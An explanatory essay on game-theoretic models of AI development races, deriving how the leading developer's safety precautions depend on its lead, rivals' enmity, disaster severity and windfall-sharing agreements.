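# How lead size affects safety precautions in formal models of AI races

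## What a formal model of an AI race contains

An AI race is a competition between developers, which may be companies or states, to be the first to build a very powerful AI system. Formal models of AI races are small mathematical games for studying the worry that developers will give up safety precautions to finish first. The simplest case has two developers, one slightly ahead. Each can go faster by skipping precautions such as capability checks and staged releases. If the leader takes every precaution, the developer behind may skip some and overtake it. If the leader skips precautions too, it keeps its place, but the system it builds is more likely to do great harm. Researchers use the models to work out how careful the leader will be and how much that depends on the size of its lead.

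In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Leaders of other American AI firms soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*), and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter making a similar call. One obstacle is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down. Yet rivals who share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome sometimes restrain each other (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Which of the two happens depends on how several quantities compare, which is hard to judge by intuition.

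### Models and forecasts

A formal model consists of stated assumptions and the conclusions that follow from them mathematically, so a critic who rejects a conclusion has to say which assumption is wrong. The mathematics is no evidence that the assumptions describe any actual pair of companies or governments, and it does not predict what a particular rival will do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explains that game theory only identifies which combinations of choices are stable, given what each side wants.

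Numbers in these models are easy to misread as forecasts. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares three racing AI companies with the same three under a common limit on research. The racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, a figure Gan took as an input from another group's worked scenario. Under the common limit, the companies take 69 months, but only if that input and a dozen others are right. Gan writes that the baseline numbers "describe a scenario" and are not estimates.

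### The basic model

Most later work starts from a model that *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out in a few pages. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University issued the paper as a technical report in October 2013, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

The model has *n* teams, each trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is how quickly it could build the technology if it took no safety precautions. This single number combines talent, money and computing power. The model assigns each team's capability independently and at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. The reported disaster risk is the probability of a disaster averaged over all the races that might occur.

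Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Scores can be negative because only their ranking matters. The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team that raises its safety level from 0.6 to 0.7 therefore lowers its score by 0.1, and if it still wins, its chance of causing a disaster falls from 40 to 30 percent. This trade-off is the same at every safety level in the model, but in real engineering the last tenth of safety may set a team back more than the first.

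The maximum capability μ, or capability range, determines how much capability matters relative to cutting precautions. Going from full precautions to none adds 1 to a team's score, whatever μ is. If μ is 0.5, a team with capability 0 that takes no precautions scores 0 and beats a team with maximum capability that takes full precautions, which scores −0.5. If μ is 4, two randomly assigned capabilities differ by more than 1 in about 56 percent of cases, and the weaker team then cannot beat a rival that takes full precautions, even by dropping all of its own.

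### What the teams want

The model assigns a utility to each of three possible outcomes for a team. Winning with a system that works safely is worth 1. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, whoever caused it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams and lies between 0 and 1. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who builds the AI as long as it works safely, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets *e* = 0.4 as meaning that a team regards another team's victory as 40 percent as bad as disaster.

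A company can have positive enmity (*e*) without bearing its competitor any ill will, because it stands to lose the market. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity. They mention that *e* could exceed 1, for teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's win, but do not analyze that case.

The model requires that the disaster wipe out the value of the race for winner and losers alike, as it might if governments responded by banning the technology altogether. The disaster need not be human extinction. Bova and colleagues note that the model also fits lasting damage to critical infrastructure from which society eventually recovers.

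A team cannot know in advance whether the winning system will work, so the model's teams compare gambles by expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For a team that wins at safety level *s*, this is *s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × 0, or *s*. For a team that loses to a rival whose safety level is *s*, it is (1 − *e*) × *s*, so a losing team also wants the winner to be careful. The encyclopedia also says that expected utility theory mispredicts people's decisions in many real-life situations.

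### A choice between two safety levels

Each team's best choice depends on what the others choose, so the modellers use the Nash equilibrium to work out which choices the teams will settle on. Roughly, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a set of choices is in Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

In a small example, a leader has capability 1.2 and a runner-up has capability 0.9, and each team knows both numbers. Enmity is 0.5. For simplicity, each team chooses between only two safety levels, 1 (full precautions) and 0.6, which gives four possible combinations.

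| Leader's safety level | Runner-up's safety level | Scores (leader, runner-up) | Winner | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected utility | Runner-up's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2, −0.1 | Leader | 0% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2, 0.3 | Runner-up | 40% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6, −0.1 | Leader | 40% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.3 | Leader | 40% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

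Suppose both teams begin with full precautions. The leader wins, nothing goes wrong, and the runner-up gets 0.5. If the runner-up drops to 0.6, it wins the race and has a 60 percent chance of a full prize, which is worth 0.6, so it drops. The leader now expects only 0.3. By also dropping to 0.6, it retakes first place and expects 0.6. Neither team then has a reason to return to full precautions, because the leader would lose the race again and the runner-up would still lose and be no better off. Both teams at 0.6 is the only Nash equilibrium among the four combinations.

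Each team ends up worse off than when both were careful (0.6 instead of 1.0 for the leader, 0.3 instead of 0.5 for the runner-up), and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 40 percent. This resembles the Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Unlike a player in that game, though, the leader does best by taking full precautions if the runner-up is careful. It cuts them because the runner-up would otherwise overtake it.

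Developers do not consult a table in practice, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might instead reach the equilibrium step by step, each reducing its safety a little in response to the others' last reduction. They calculate the equilibrium directly rather than modeling these steps.

### The lead

The lead, written Δ, is the capability of the top team minus that of the runner-up. In the example it is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. Because a team's score is its capability minus its safety, the lead is in the same units as safety. A lead of 0.3 means that the leader can choose 0.3 more safety than its rival and still tie. If the runner-up chooses 0.6, for instance, the leader can go up to 0.9, where both teams score 0.3.

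Newspapers usually give leads in months, and converting months into Δ requires knowing how long precautions would delay a developer. Full precautions lower a developer's score by 1, so if they would delay it by ten months, a three-month lead corresponds to a Δ of 0.3. If they would delay it by only three months, the same lead corresponds to a Δ of 1, and the leader could take every precaution and still draw level with a rival that took none. So a claim that some country or company is far ahead is, by itself, little evidence about safety.

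The size of the lead determines how much precaution the leader can take without being overtaken, while enmity affects how much risk the runner-up will accept to get ahead. In the full model, teams can choose any safety level from 0 to 1. When every team's capability is public, the leader chooses a level equal to the lead divided by enmity.

### Assumptions that later models change

Armstrong and colleagues knew their model was simple, and they list several ways to refine it in a footnote. Later researchers have explored most of these refinements and some others. The model's implications about leads depend most on five assumptions.

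1. **The higher score always wins.** A team ahead by a hair is as sure of victory as a team ahead by a mile. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call this a strong assumption, since research involves luck and a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. In their version a higher score only improves the odds, by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is.

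2. **Only the winner can cause the disaster.** The losers' safety levels influence what the winner chooses, but a loser's own system never harms anyone. The reasoning in *Racing to the Precipice* is that a team whose careless AI arrives first has, by definition, won. That makes sense if the first system settles everything. It makes less sense if several developers run dangerous systems side by side, and in Gan's model a catastrophe at any one company destroys what all of them stand to gain.

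3. **Teams choose once.** Nobody sees a rival speed up and responds, and nobody slows down for a year and then resumes. The lead is fixed before the teams choose and never changes. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) has two players choosing between safe and unsafe development over many rounds, with earnings from intermediate products along the way. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change speed at any moment, while a threshold for what counts as safe rises steadily in the background. A leader that pauses there can watch the other firm catch up.

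4. **Safety only slows a team down.** Each precaution costs score and brings no commercial or technical advantage. Yet a company with a record of accidents may lose customers, and some safety work may make a system more useful. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention one earlier model in which investments in safety and in research progress complement each other. If much of the safety work that developers actually do is of this sort, the basic model overstates what caution costs them.

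5. **Everyone knows the odds.** The three cases that Armstrong and colleagues solve differ in what teams know about capabilities: nobody's, only their own, or everybody's. In all three, a team that chooses a safety level of 0.8 knows that its system has exactly a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. Nobody has that knowledge about advanced AI. Roussel and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe in a race at 15 percent, and one of the sources they draw on covers more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent likelihood of disasters on that scale. States and companies act on the risk they perceive, as Roussel and colleagues stress. A team that believed its safety level to be 0.95 when it was really 0.7 would race as though the danger were a sixth of its true size.

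## Why a bigger lead buys more safety in the basic model

Armstrong and colleagues state that when all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, but they omit most of the derivation. It requires only the basic model's scores and utilities, and is easiest to follow with two teams.

### The runner-up's decision

Suppose the leader chooses safety level *s*. The runner-up's capability is lower by Δ, so to finish first it must choose a safety level below *s* − Δ. Going much lower would add risk without changing who wins. A team that wins gets a utility equal to its own safety level, so overtaking gives the runner-up just under *s* − Δ. If the runner-up stays behind, the leader's system works with probability *s*, and the runner-up gets (1 − *e*) × *s*.

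The runner-up therefore stays behind when

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*)

Subtracting *s* from both sides and changing the signs gives *es* ≤ Δ, which is the same as *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader also gets a utility equal to its safety level if it wins, so it wants *s* to be as high as possible without losing the race. The highest such level is

*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is greater than *e*

At exactly this level, the two teams can have equal scores, so the model has to award ties to the leader. Without that rule, the leader would choose a slightly lower level, and nothing else would change.

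In the condition *es* ≤ Δ, *es* is what the runner-up gains by winning with a system of a given safety instead of losing to a rival with an equally safe one. Δ is the extra risk it must accept to win, since its system has to be at least that much less safe than the leader's. When the lead is small, so is the extra risk, and the runner-up will overtake unless it has little to gain. The leader can make that gain small only by lowering its own safety level, because winning is worth little with a system that will probably fail. It lowers its safety just enough to stop the runner-up from undercutting it, and would take every precaution if it had no rival.

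In a race between teams with capabilities 0.8 and 0.5, the lead is 0.3. The table shows the runner-up's options at several safety levels the leader might choose.

| Leader's safety level | Value of overtaking (just under) | Value of staying behind, *e* = 0.5 | Value of staying behind, *e* = 1 | Runner-up overtakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Cannot overtake | 0.15 | 0 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | Only if *e* = 1 |
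| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 | Only if *e* = 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |

At *e* = 1, the leader can set its precautions no higher than 0.3, and the race ends in disaster 70 percent of the time. The runner-up gets nothing if it loses, so it would take any chance of winning, and the leader is secure only if the runner-up could not pass it even by taking no precautions. At *e* = 0.5, the leader can raise its precautions to 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40 percent. The runner-up then chooses 0.3, both teams score 0.2, and the leader wins the tie.

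If the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.4, the leader's safety level rises to 0.4 at *e* = 1 and to 0.8 at *e* = 0.5. Only the difference between the teams' capabilities matters, so capabilities of 3.8 and 3.5 would give the same safety levels as 0.8 and 0.5. Progress that lifts both teams equally therefore makes neither more careful. Teams further back don't change the leader's choice either, since they would have to accept even more extra risk than the runner-up to get ahead.

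### The average over many races

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the disaster risk averaged over all races, which depends on how large leads tend to be. If the capabilities of *n* teams are scattered at random between 0 and μ, they divide that interval into *n* + 1 pieces with the same average length. The lead is the piece between the two highest capabilities, so its average length is μ/(*n* + 1).

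When μ is below *e*, no lead can be larger than *e*, and no leader reaches full precautions. The average safety level is then the average lead divided by *e*, and the rest is risk:

Disaster risk = 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1))

For two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the average lead is one third and the average disaster risk is 67 percent, but individual races vary widely. Small leads are more common than large ones. In half of the races the lead is below 0.29, which puts the chance of disaster above 71 percent, and only one race in a hundred has a lead above 0.9.

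When μ is larger than *e*, some leads exceed *e*, and the simple formula would assign those leaders safety levels above 1. Armstrong and colleagues' full formula has a third term that removes the excess:

Disaster risk = 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)<sup>*n*+1</sup>/(*e*(*n* + 1)μ<sup>*n*</sup>)

With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the first two terms give a risk of 33 percent and the correction adds 8 points, for a total of 42 percent after rounding. The next table shows how the risk changes with μ, with the same number of teams and *e*.

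| Capability range (μ) | Average lead | Races in which the leader takes every precaution | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 56% | 23% |

The risk falls because a larger μ spreads the teams' capabilities further apart, while the most a team can gain by skimping on safety stays at 1. Leads therefore become large relative to what a rival could make up by cutting precautions. As μ approaches 0, the teams become almost equal in capability, so any small cut in safety is enough to take first place, and in equilibrium no team takes precautions.

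Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to change μ, since it depends mostly on the technology. They suggest steering research toward approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Bova and colleagues interpret μ as the difficulty of building the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe, which gives policy more scope to change it. If better tools halved the delay that precautions cause, capability would count for twice as much relative to safety, and μ would double. In the table, raising μ from 1 to 2 lowers the risk from 67 to 42 percent without any team becoming more skilled.

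### Other equilibria

When enmity is below 1, *s* = Δ/*e* is only one of many Nash equilibria, and Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss the others. In the race between capabilities 0.8 and 0.5 at *e* = 0.5, suppose the runner-up takes no precautions. The leader would lose if it went above 0.3, so it chooses 0.3. The runner-up loses, and a loser's own safety level does not affect its payoff, so it has no reason to become more careful. Neither team can do better by changing its choice alone, so this is also an equilibrium, with a 70 percent chance of disaster instead of 40. More generally, the leader's safety level can lie anywhere between Δ and Δ/*e* (and never above 1), with the runner-up exactly Δ below it.

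In these extra equilibria, the runner-up is more reckless than its own interest warrants. If the leader raised its precautions to 0.4, a runner-up without precautions would win with a system certain to cause a disaster and get 0, whereas it would get 0.2 by losing. Taking no precautions leaves the runner-up no worse off only because the leader does not raise its own that far.

The same problem arises in price competition. Suppose two firms sell an identical product, one firm's cost is 6 per unit and the other's is 10, and every customer buys from whichever charges less. The standard answer is that the low-cost firm charges 10 and serves the whole market. Erlei shows in *Some forgotten equilibria of the Bertrand duopoly!?* that any price from 6 to 10 can be an equilibrium if the low-cost firm gets all the customers when prices are equal. The high-cost firm can safely set a price of 7, below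 its cost, because the low-cost firm matches that price and gets every customer.

Economists usually exclude such equilibria because they rely on a weakly dominated strategy, meaning one that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. Naming a price below cost is weakly dominated. The reckless safety level in the race is too, because the runner-up does at least as well at 0.3 as at 0 whatever the leader chooses, and sometimes better. Kartik (2010), in *A Note on Undominated Bertrand Equilibria*, proves that once firms avoid weakly dominated strategies, the low-cost firm always serves the whole market at a price equal to its rival's cost. In the race, the counterpart of that price is Δ/*e*.

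Erlei doubts that this settles the matter, pointing out that the standard equilibrium often relies on a weakly dominated strategy too. The same is true of the race, where a runner-up with a safety level of exactly 0.3 would never do worse, and might do better, at 0.31. Kartik's proof avoids this problem by having the high-cost firm pick its price at random from a narrow band just above its cost. This strategy is not weakly dominated, and it still keeps the other firm from charging more. A runner-up that picked its safety level at random from a narrow band just above 0.3 would restrain the leader in the same way. The formula Δ/*e* also has independent support. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race that luck can decide, and their result approaches Δ/*e* as the role of luck shrinks to zero.

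Erlei argues that the choice between equilibria should depend on the situation being modeled. The leader's safety level is Δ/*e* in the safest equilibrium but only Δ in the least safe one, whatever the enmity. For two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the average disaster risk is 42 percent in the safest equilibrium and 67 percent in the least safe. A leader with good reason to think its rival reckless may face a risk closer to 67 percent. In both equilibria, though, the leader's safety level rises with its lead until it takes full precautions.

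### Leads in months

When a lead is measured in months, the leader's safety level also depends on how long full precautions would delay a team. With a lead of *L* months and a delay of *D* months, the safety level is *L*/(*eD*), up to a maximum of 1, so halving the delay raises safety as much as doubling the lead. At *e* = 0.5, a leader three months ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6 if the delay is ten months and 1, meaning full precautions, if it is six.

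The conversion assumes that every precaution causes the same delay, but Gan's model of three AI companies suggests how much the delay can vary. In that model, a company becomes more cautious by putting a smaller share of its computing power into capability research, which gives safety research more time before each new stage. Halving the share from 50 to 25 percent moves the company's finish from 18 months to 22.1. The delay is only about four months partly because computing power keeps growing, so a slower company has more of it at each stage. A company with a four-month lead could therefore run at about half effort and still finish level with a rival at full speed.

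Further cuts to the research share use up more of the lead. At a share of 50 percent, cutting one percentage point uses up 0.11 months, so one month of lead allows a cut of about nine points. At 25 percent, Gan's formula implies that a month allows a cut of only about four points. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario, but the pattern results from growing computing power and diminishing returns to research, which are plausible outside it. Where these conditions hold, a modest lead could easily allow the first reductions in speed, but deeper ones much less easily.

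Between countries, even the size of the initial lead is hard to measure. Roussel and colleagues define the capability gap between two states as a combination of computing power, research progress and GDP, none of which is measured in months or units of safety. Their states can only race or pause. When the two are nearly level, they still race unless they consider a catastrophe bad enough to outweigh the fear of losing. All of these comparisons treat the lead as given, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model the firm behind can catch up while the leader pauses.

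### Safety work that costs no speed

Many later models share the basic model's assumption that safety only slows a team down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, for example, describes safety as a tax on capability, because capability checks and staged releases slow a developer down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes an "alignment tax", meaning that testing whether an AI system's behavior matches human goals slows progress. The LessWrong forum's reference entry *Alignment tax* defines the term more broadly, as extra developer time, extra computing power or lower performance. It adds that if the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system.

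Critics of the assumption argue that for some safety work the tax is zero or negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post on the same forum, argues for techniques that make a system both better aligned and more capable, so that even developers who care only about capability would adopt them. Some evidence suggests that the tax can at least be small. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a method that adds synthetic data to a model's usual training data, needs no new algorithms and appears to have only a marginal effect on general capabilities. This result covers only one technique and provides little evidence of how much time a developer would lose by holding back a finished system for months of testing.

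Suppose the basic model is changed so that precautions up to 0.5 on the safety scale do not slow a team down, and only precautions beyond that point lower its score. In the race between capabilities 0.8 and 0.5, neither team can then gain by going below 0.5. The leader can use its lead of 0.3 to take precautions above that level, and it chooses 0.8. The chance of disaster falls to 20 percent, compared with 70 percent in the original race at *e* = 1 and 40 percent at *e* = 0.5.

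A smaller amount of free safety can have no effect. If only the first 0.2 of the scale is free, the leader's safety level rises from 0.3 to 0.5 at *e* = 1 but stays at 0.6 at *e* = 0.5. In the original race at *e* = 0.5, the runner-up would not have gone below 0.3, so making the first 0.2 free rules out nothing it might have done. Free safety helps only when it exceeds the precautions the runner-up would have taken anyway. Beyond the free part of the scale, the lead matters as before, because further precautions still slow the leader down.

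How much safety work is free probably depends on the kind of harm. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models an AI provider that sells access to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve customers. A chatbot that gives unqualified legal advice loses the agency money or damages its reputation, so the agency will pay for a safer one. In this model, more safety training does not make the system less useful, and competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider may still invest too little because it does not get the full benefit of its safety work.

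Tsoy limits the analysis to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks. The distinction matters because a travel agency suffers most of the damage from its own chatbot's mistakes, while a catastrophe would harm everyone. Commercial pressure is a good reason to expect developers to fix errors that annoy customers, even when their lead is small, but a much weaker reason to expect them to spend months checking for dangers no customer has noticed yet. The formula Δ/*e* is best read as applying to time-consuming precautions like these checks.

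### When full safety is not the best choice

A leader whose lead is at least *e* takes every precaution. In the basic model this is the best possible outcome, because the model places no value on getting AI sooner. If AI also makes people richer, the socially best choice may involve accepting some risk, and it is less obvious that a large lead would bring that choice about. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) examines this case. It is an unfinished student draft, apparently of a bachelor's thesis, and some sentences still contain placeholders. Its results therefore deserve less weight than those of a finished paper, although the main calculation is easy to check.

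In Currie's model, two teams each choose how much AI to use. In the numerical example, each unit of use adds about 10 percent to consumption and about 1 percent to existential risk. The team with the larger sum of starting capability and AI use wins, and the loser gets 70 percent of the winner's consumption. A planner who cared about everyone's welfare would use 40 units, which multiplies consumption by 55 and leaves a 67 percent chance of survival. The planner accepts these odds because of the model's assumptions about how people value wealth against survival, which a reader may well reject.

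If the leader is at least 3.6 units ahead, it can use the 40 units the planner would choose and still win, because overtaking is not worth the extra risk to the runner-up. With half that lead, the leader has to use 139 units to stay in front. The chance of survival then drops from about 67 percent to about 25 percent (the draft misprints these as 0.67% and 0.25%), and expected utility is 4.9, less than the 6 that people would have without AI.

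Currie also finds that a larger lead can make the race more dangerous, but only in extreme cases. The example assumes that the teams start out equally rich, but a country that is far behind in AI may also be poorer, and poorer people in this model will risk more for extra consumption. This makes the runner-up harder to deter, which counteracts some of the safety gained from a larger lead. Safety still generally improves with the lead, but by less than when the teams are equally rich.

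A second model in the draft separates safety from speed. Teams divide their income between consumption, safety and computing power, so safety costs money but does not directly slow anyone down. The follower sees the leader's choices before deciding whether to race. When the leader spends more on safety, the follower finds losing more acceptable and overtaking no easier. Extra care therefore helps keep the follower from racing, whereas in the basic model it makes the leader easier to overtake. Outcomes in Currie's calculations again improve as the lead grows.

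## How much losing the race matters

Until the leader takes full precautions, its safety level is Δ/*e*, the size of its lead divided by enmity. Halving enmity therefore raises the leader's safety level as much as doubling its lead.

For two teams with μ = 1 and public capabilities, halving enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the average disaster risk from 67 to 42 percent. In this case the risk formula simplifies to *e* − *e*²/3, so the risk is close to *e* when enmity is low.

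| Enmity (*e*) | Safety from a lead of 0.1 | Races in which the leader takes every precaution | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 6% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 25% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 56% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 81% | 10% |

These figures are for the safest equilibrium. In the least safe one, lower enmity does not help.

### Where enmity comes from

In whatever units a team values the possible outcomes, enmity is

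*e* = (value of winning − value of losing) / (value of winning − value of a disaster)

Suppose a company expects to be worth $100 billion if it wins, $60 billion if a rival wins and nothing after a disaster. Its enmity is 0.4. If it learns that a winning rival would drive it out of business, leaving it worth $20 billion, its enmity rises to 0.8. If instead the market grows so that the winner would be worth $200 billion, but the company would still be worth $60 billion if it lost, its enmity rises to 0.7.

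Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish the same two sources of enmity between states, existing hostility and the size of the advantage at stake. As an example of the first, they suggest that the United States accepted more risk in building the atomic bomb because it feared a German victory, and would have accepted less if Britain had been the competitor. When the advantage is small, as with a new fighter jet or tank, even bitter rivals are unlikely to skip many safety precautions, because coming second does them little harm.

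The atomic bomb project is an imperfect example of the effect of hostility. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in a note that it kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear Germany would lose the war. The distinction is still useful for policy, because better relations between two governments reduce hostility but may do little about a technology that would give either one a decisive military advantage.

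### When the teams differ in enmity

The runner-up's decision in Armstrong and colleagues' model implies what happens when teams differ in enmity, a case they do not work out. The *e* in the condition for staying behind is the runner-up's enmity, so the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the runner-up's enmity and does not depend on the leader's own enmity.

A leader's low enmity is no reason to expect a safe race. With a lead of 0.3, a leader with an enmity of 0.1 can choose a safety level of only 0.3 if the runner-up has an enmity of 1. If the two teams swap enmities, the leader can take every precaution. If one team has an enmity of 0.5 and the other an enmity of 1, and either is equally likely to be ahead (with μ = 1), the average risk is 42 percent when the more hostile team leads and 67 percent when the less hostile team leads.

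In the basic model, a leader that hardly minds losing can reduce the danger by letting the runner-up win, but only if it can commit to taking full precautions. With a lead of 0.3 and a runner-up enmity of 1, the runner-up would then win at a safety level of just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster would be about 30 percent instead of 70. Without the commitment, this outcome is not an equilibrium. Once the runner-up has chosen its safety level, the leader can retake first place by lowering its own slightly below 1, which is better for it than losing. The runner-up then has to cut its precautions again.

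### Enmity above 1

The formula Δ/*e* fails when enmity is above 1, meaning that the runner-up would prefer a disaster to the leader's success, because it ignores that the runner-up cannot go below zero precautions. It would wrongly give a safety level below Δ, with the leader taking almost no precautions as enmity grew.

If the leader sets *s* = Δ, a runner-up that takes no precautions can only tie, and the leader wins ties. The leader can therefore choose this level however much the runner-up hates losing. It cannot go higher, because the runner-up would then overtake it with an almost certainly disastrous system. This too is derived from the basic model and is not a published result. It implies that with two teams and μ = 1, the risk stays at 67 percent for every enmity of 1 or more.

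The limit holds only because the runner-up in the model cannot do harm except by winning. A real team that preferred a disaster to losing might sabotage or attack the leader.

### Promising to share the winnings

Because only the runner-up's enmity matters, a leader can make itself safer by making defeat less bad for its rival. Bova and colleagues study one way to do this, the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Companies that sign it promise to donate a large share of any extremely high profits from AI to good causes.

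In the model, the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. How much the companies like the causes that receive it is measured by a "donation enmity", *q*, on the same scale as ordinary enmity. At *q* = 0 a donated dollar is as good to a company as a dollar it keeps, and at *q* = 1 the donation is as bad as a disaster. Winner and loser both value the donated part equally, so the race is only about the rest of the prize. The companies behave as if their enmity were

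*e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ*q*)

For example, in the race between capabilities 0.8 and 0.5 at *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6. If both companies promise half the prize to causes with a donation enmity of 0.2, their effective enmity falls to 0.28. This is less than the lead of 0.3, so the leader takes every precaution. The leader's expected utility rises from 0.6 to 0.9 even though it gives away half the prize, and the runner-up's rises from 0.3 to 0.65. A promise of about 45 percent would have been enough to make the leader take every precaution.

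Companies that sign before they know who is ahead have to promise the whole prize to guarantee full safety, because the lead might turn out to be tiny. Bova and colleagues find that signing can still be worthwhile. With two companies, μ = 2 and *e* = 0.5, it is worthwhile if donation enmity is no more than about 0.4. Companies are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. At μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the limit is 0.83, so they would sign even if they thought the donation nearly as bad as a disaster.

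If the companies already know each other's capabilities, a suitable clause exists whenever donation enmity is 0.5 or less, unless the leader would take full precautions anyway and so gain nothing by signing.

These results depend on the clause taking effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company can benefit from the others' promises without making its own. They also depend on the winner paying. Bova and colleagues call the clause credible because companies would rarely want to leave it during the race. But after the race, the winner already has its safe system and gains nothing in the model by handing over the money. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might even become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. If the runner-up doubts that it will see the benefits, the clause does not reduce its enmity.

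### How bad a disaster would be

Enmity also depends on how bad a disaster would be. Suppose that for the company worth $100 billion if it wins and $60 billion if it loses, a disaster would be as bad as losing $100 billion, instead of leaving it with nothing. The gap between winning and disaster doubles to $200 billion, and enmity falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

The same change can be made in the basic model by letting a disaster be worth −*C* instead of 0, while winning stays at 1 and losing at 1 − *e*. Working through the runner-up's decision again gives a safety level of

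*s* = Δ(1 + *C*)/*e*

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 if *C* = 0 and 0.6 if *C* = 1. It reaches full precautions when *C* is about 2.3, meaning that the disaster is 2.3 times as bad as victory is good. Overtaking requires the runner-up to accept extra risk, and that risk deters it more when the disaster would be worse.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove a more general result for races that luck can decide. Whatever states know about each other's capabilities, expected safety rises or stays the same as disasters become worse for the states on average. If democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding disasters, then races between autocracies are more dangerous than races between democracies. A democracy also takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy's corner-cutting.

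The claim depends on its assumption about democracies. Emery-Xu and colleagues support that assumption with a finding that democracies tend to take more care to reduce casualties in military conflict, which is fairly different from preventing accidents with new technology. In their own history of the atomic bomb, the United States, a democracy, went ahead with the first nuclear test although the physicist Edward Teller feared that it might ignite the atmosphere.

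In the basic model, where luck plays no part, the leader's choice depends on the runner-up's view of disaster and not on the leader's own. A democracy that leads an unconcerned autocracy would therefore be less careful than an autocracy that leads a worried democracy.

### A choice between racing and pausing

Roussel and colleagues ask when two states would both choose to pause the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every economically relevant field. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses has none. The front-runner has an advantage of Δ, but luck can also affect who wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. The winner's advantage, *W*, is similar to enmity, but because *C* can be large, the equivalent of enmity in the basic model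 is *W*/(1 + *C*).

The table below lists the values of *C* for which each outcome is stable, calculated from their formulas with *W* = 1 and low technological uncertainty (0.1 in their units).

| Front-runner's advantage (Δ) | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Front-runner pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
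| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | Never | Never | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

When the states are level, both have the same reasons to race or pause. In the middle range, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, but would race if it expected the other to race. As one state's lead grows, the leader becomes more willing to pause because it will probably win anyway. The state behind becomes less willing, because it has little chance of winning if it pauses and so most of the wins it could get by racing are ones it would otherwise miss.

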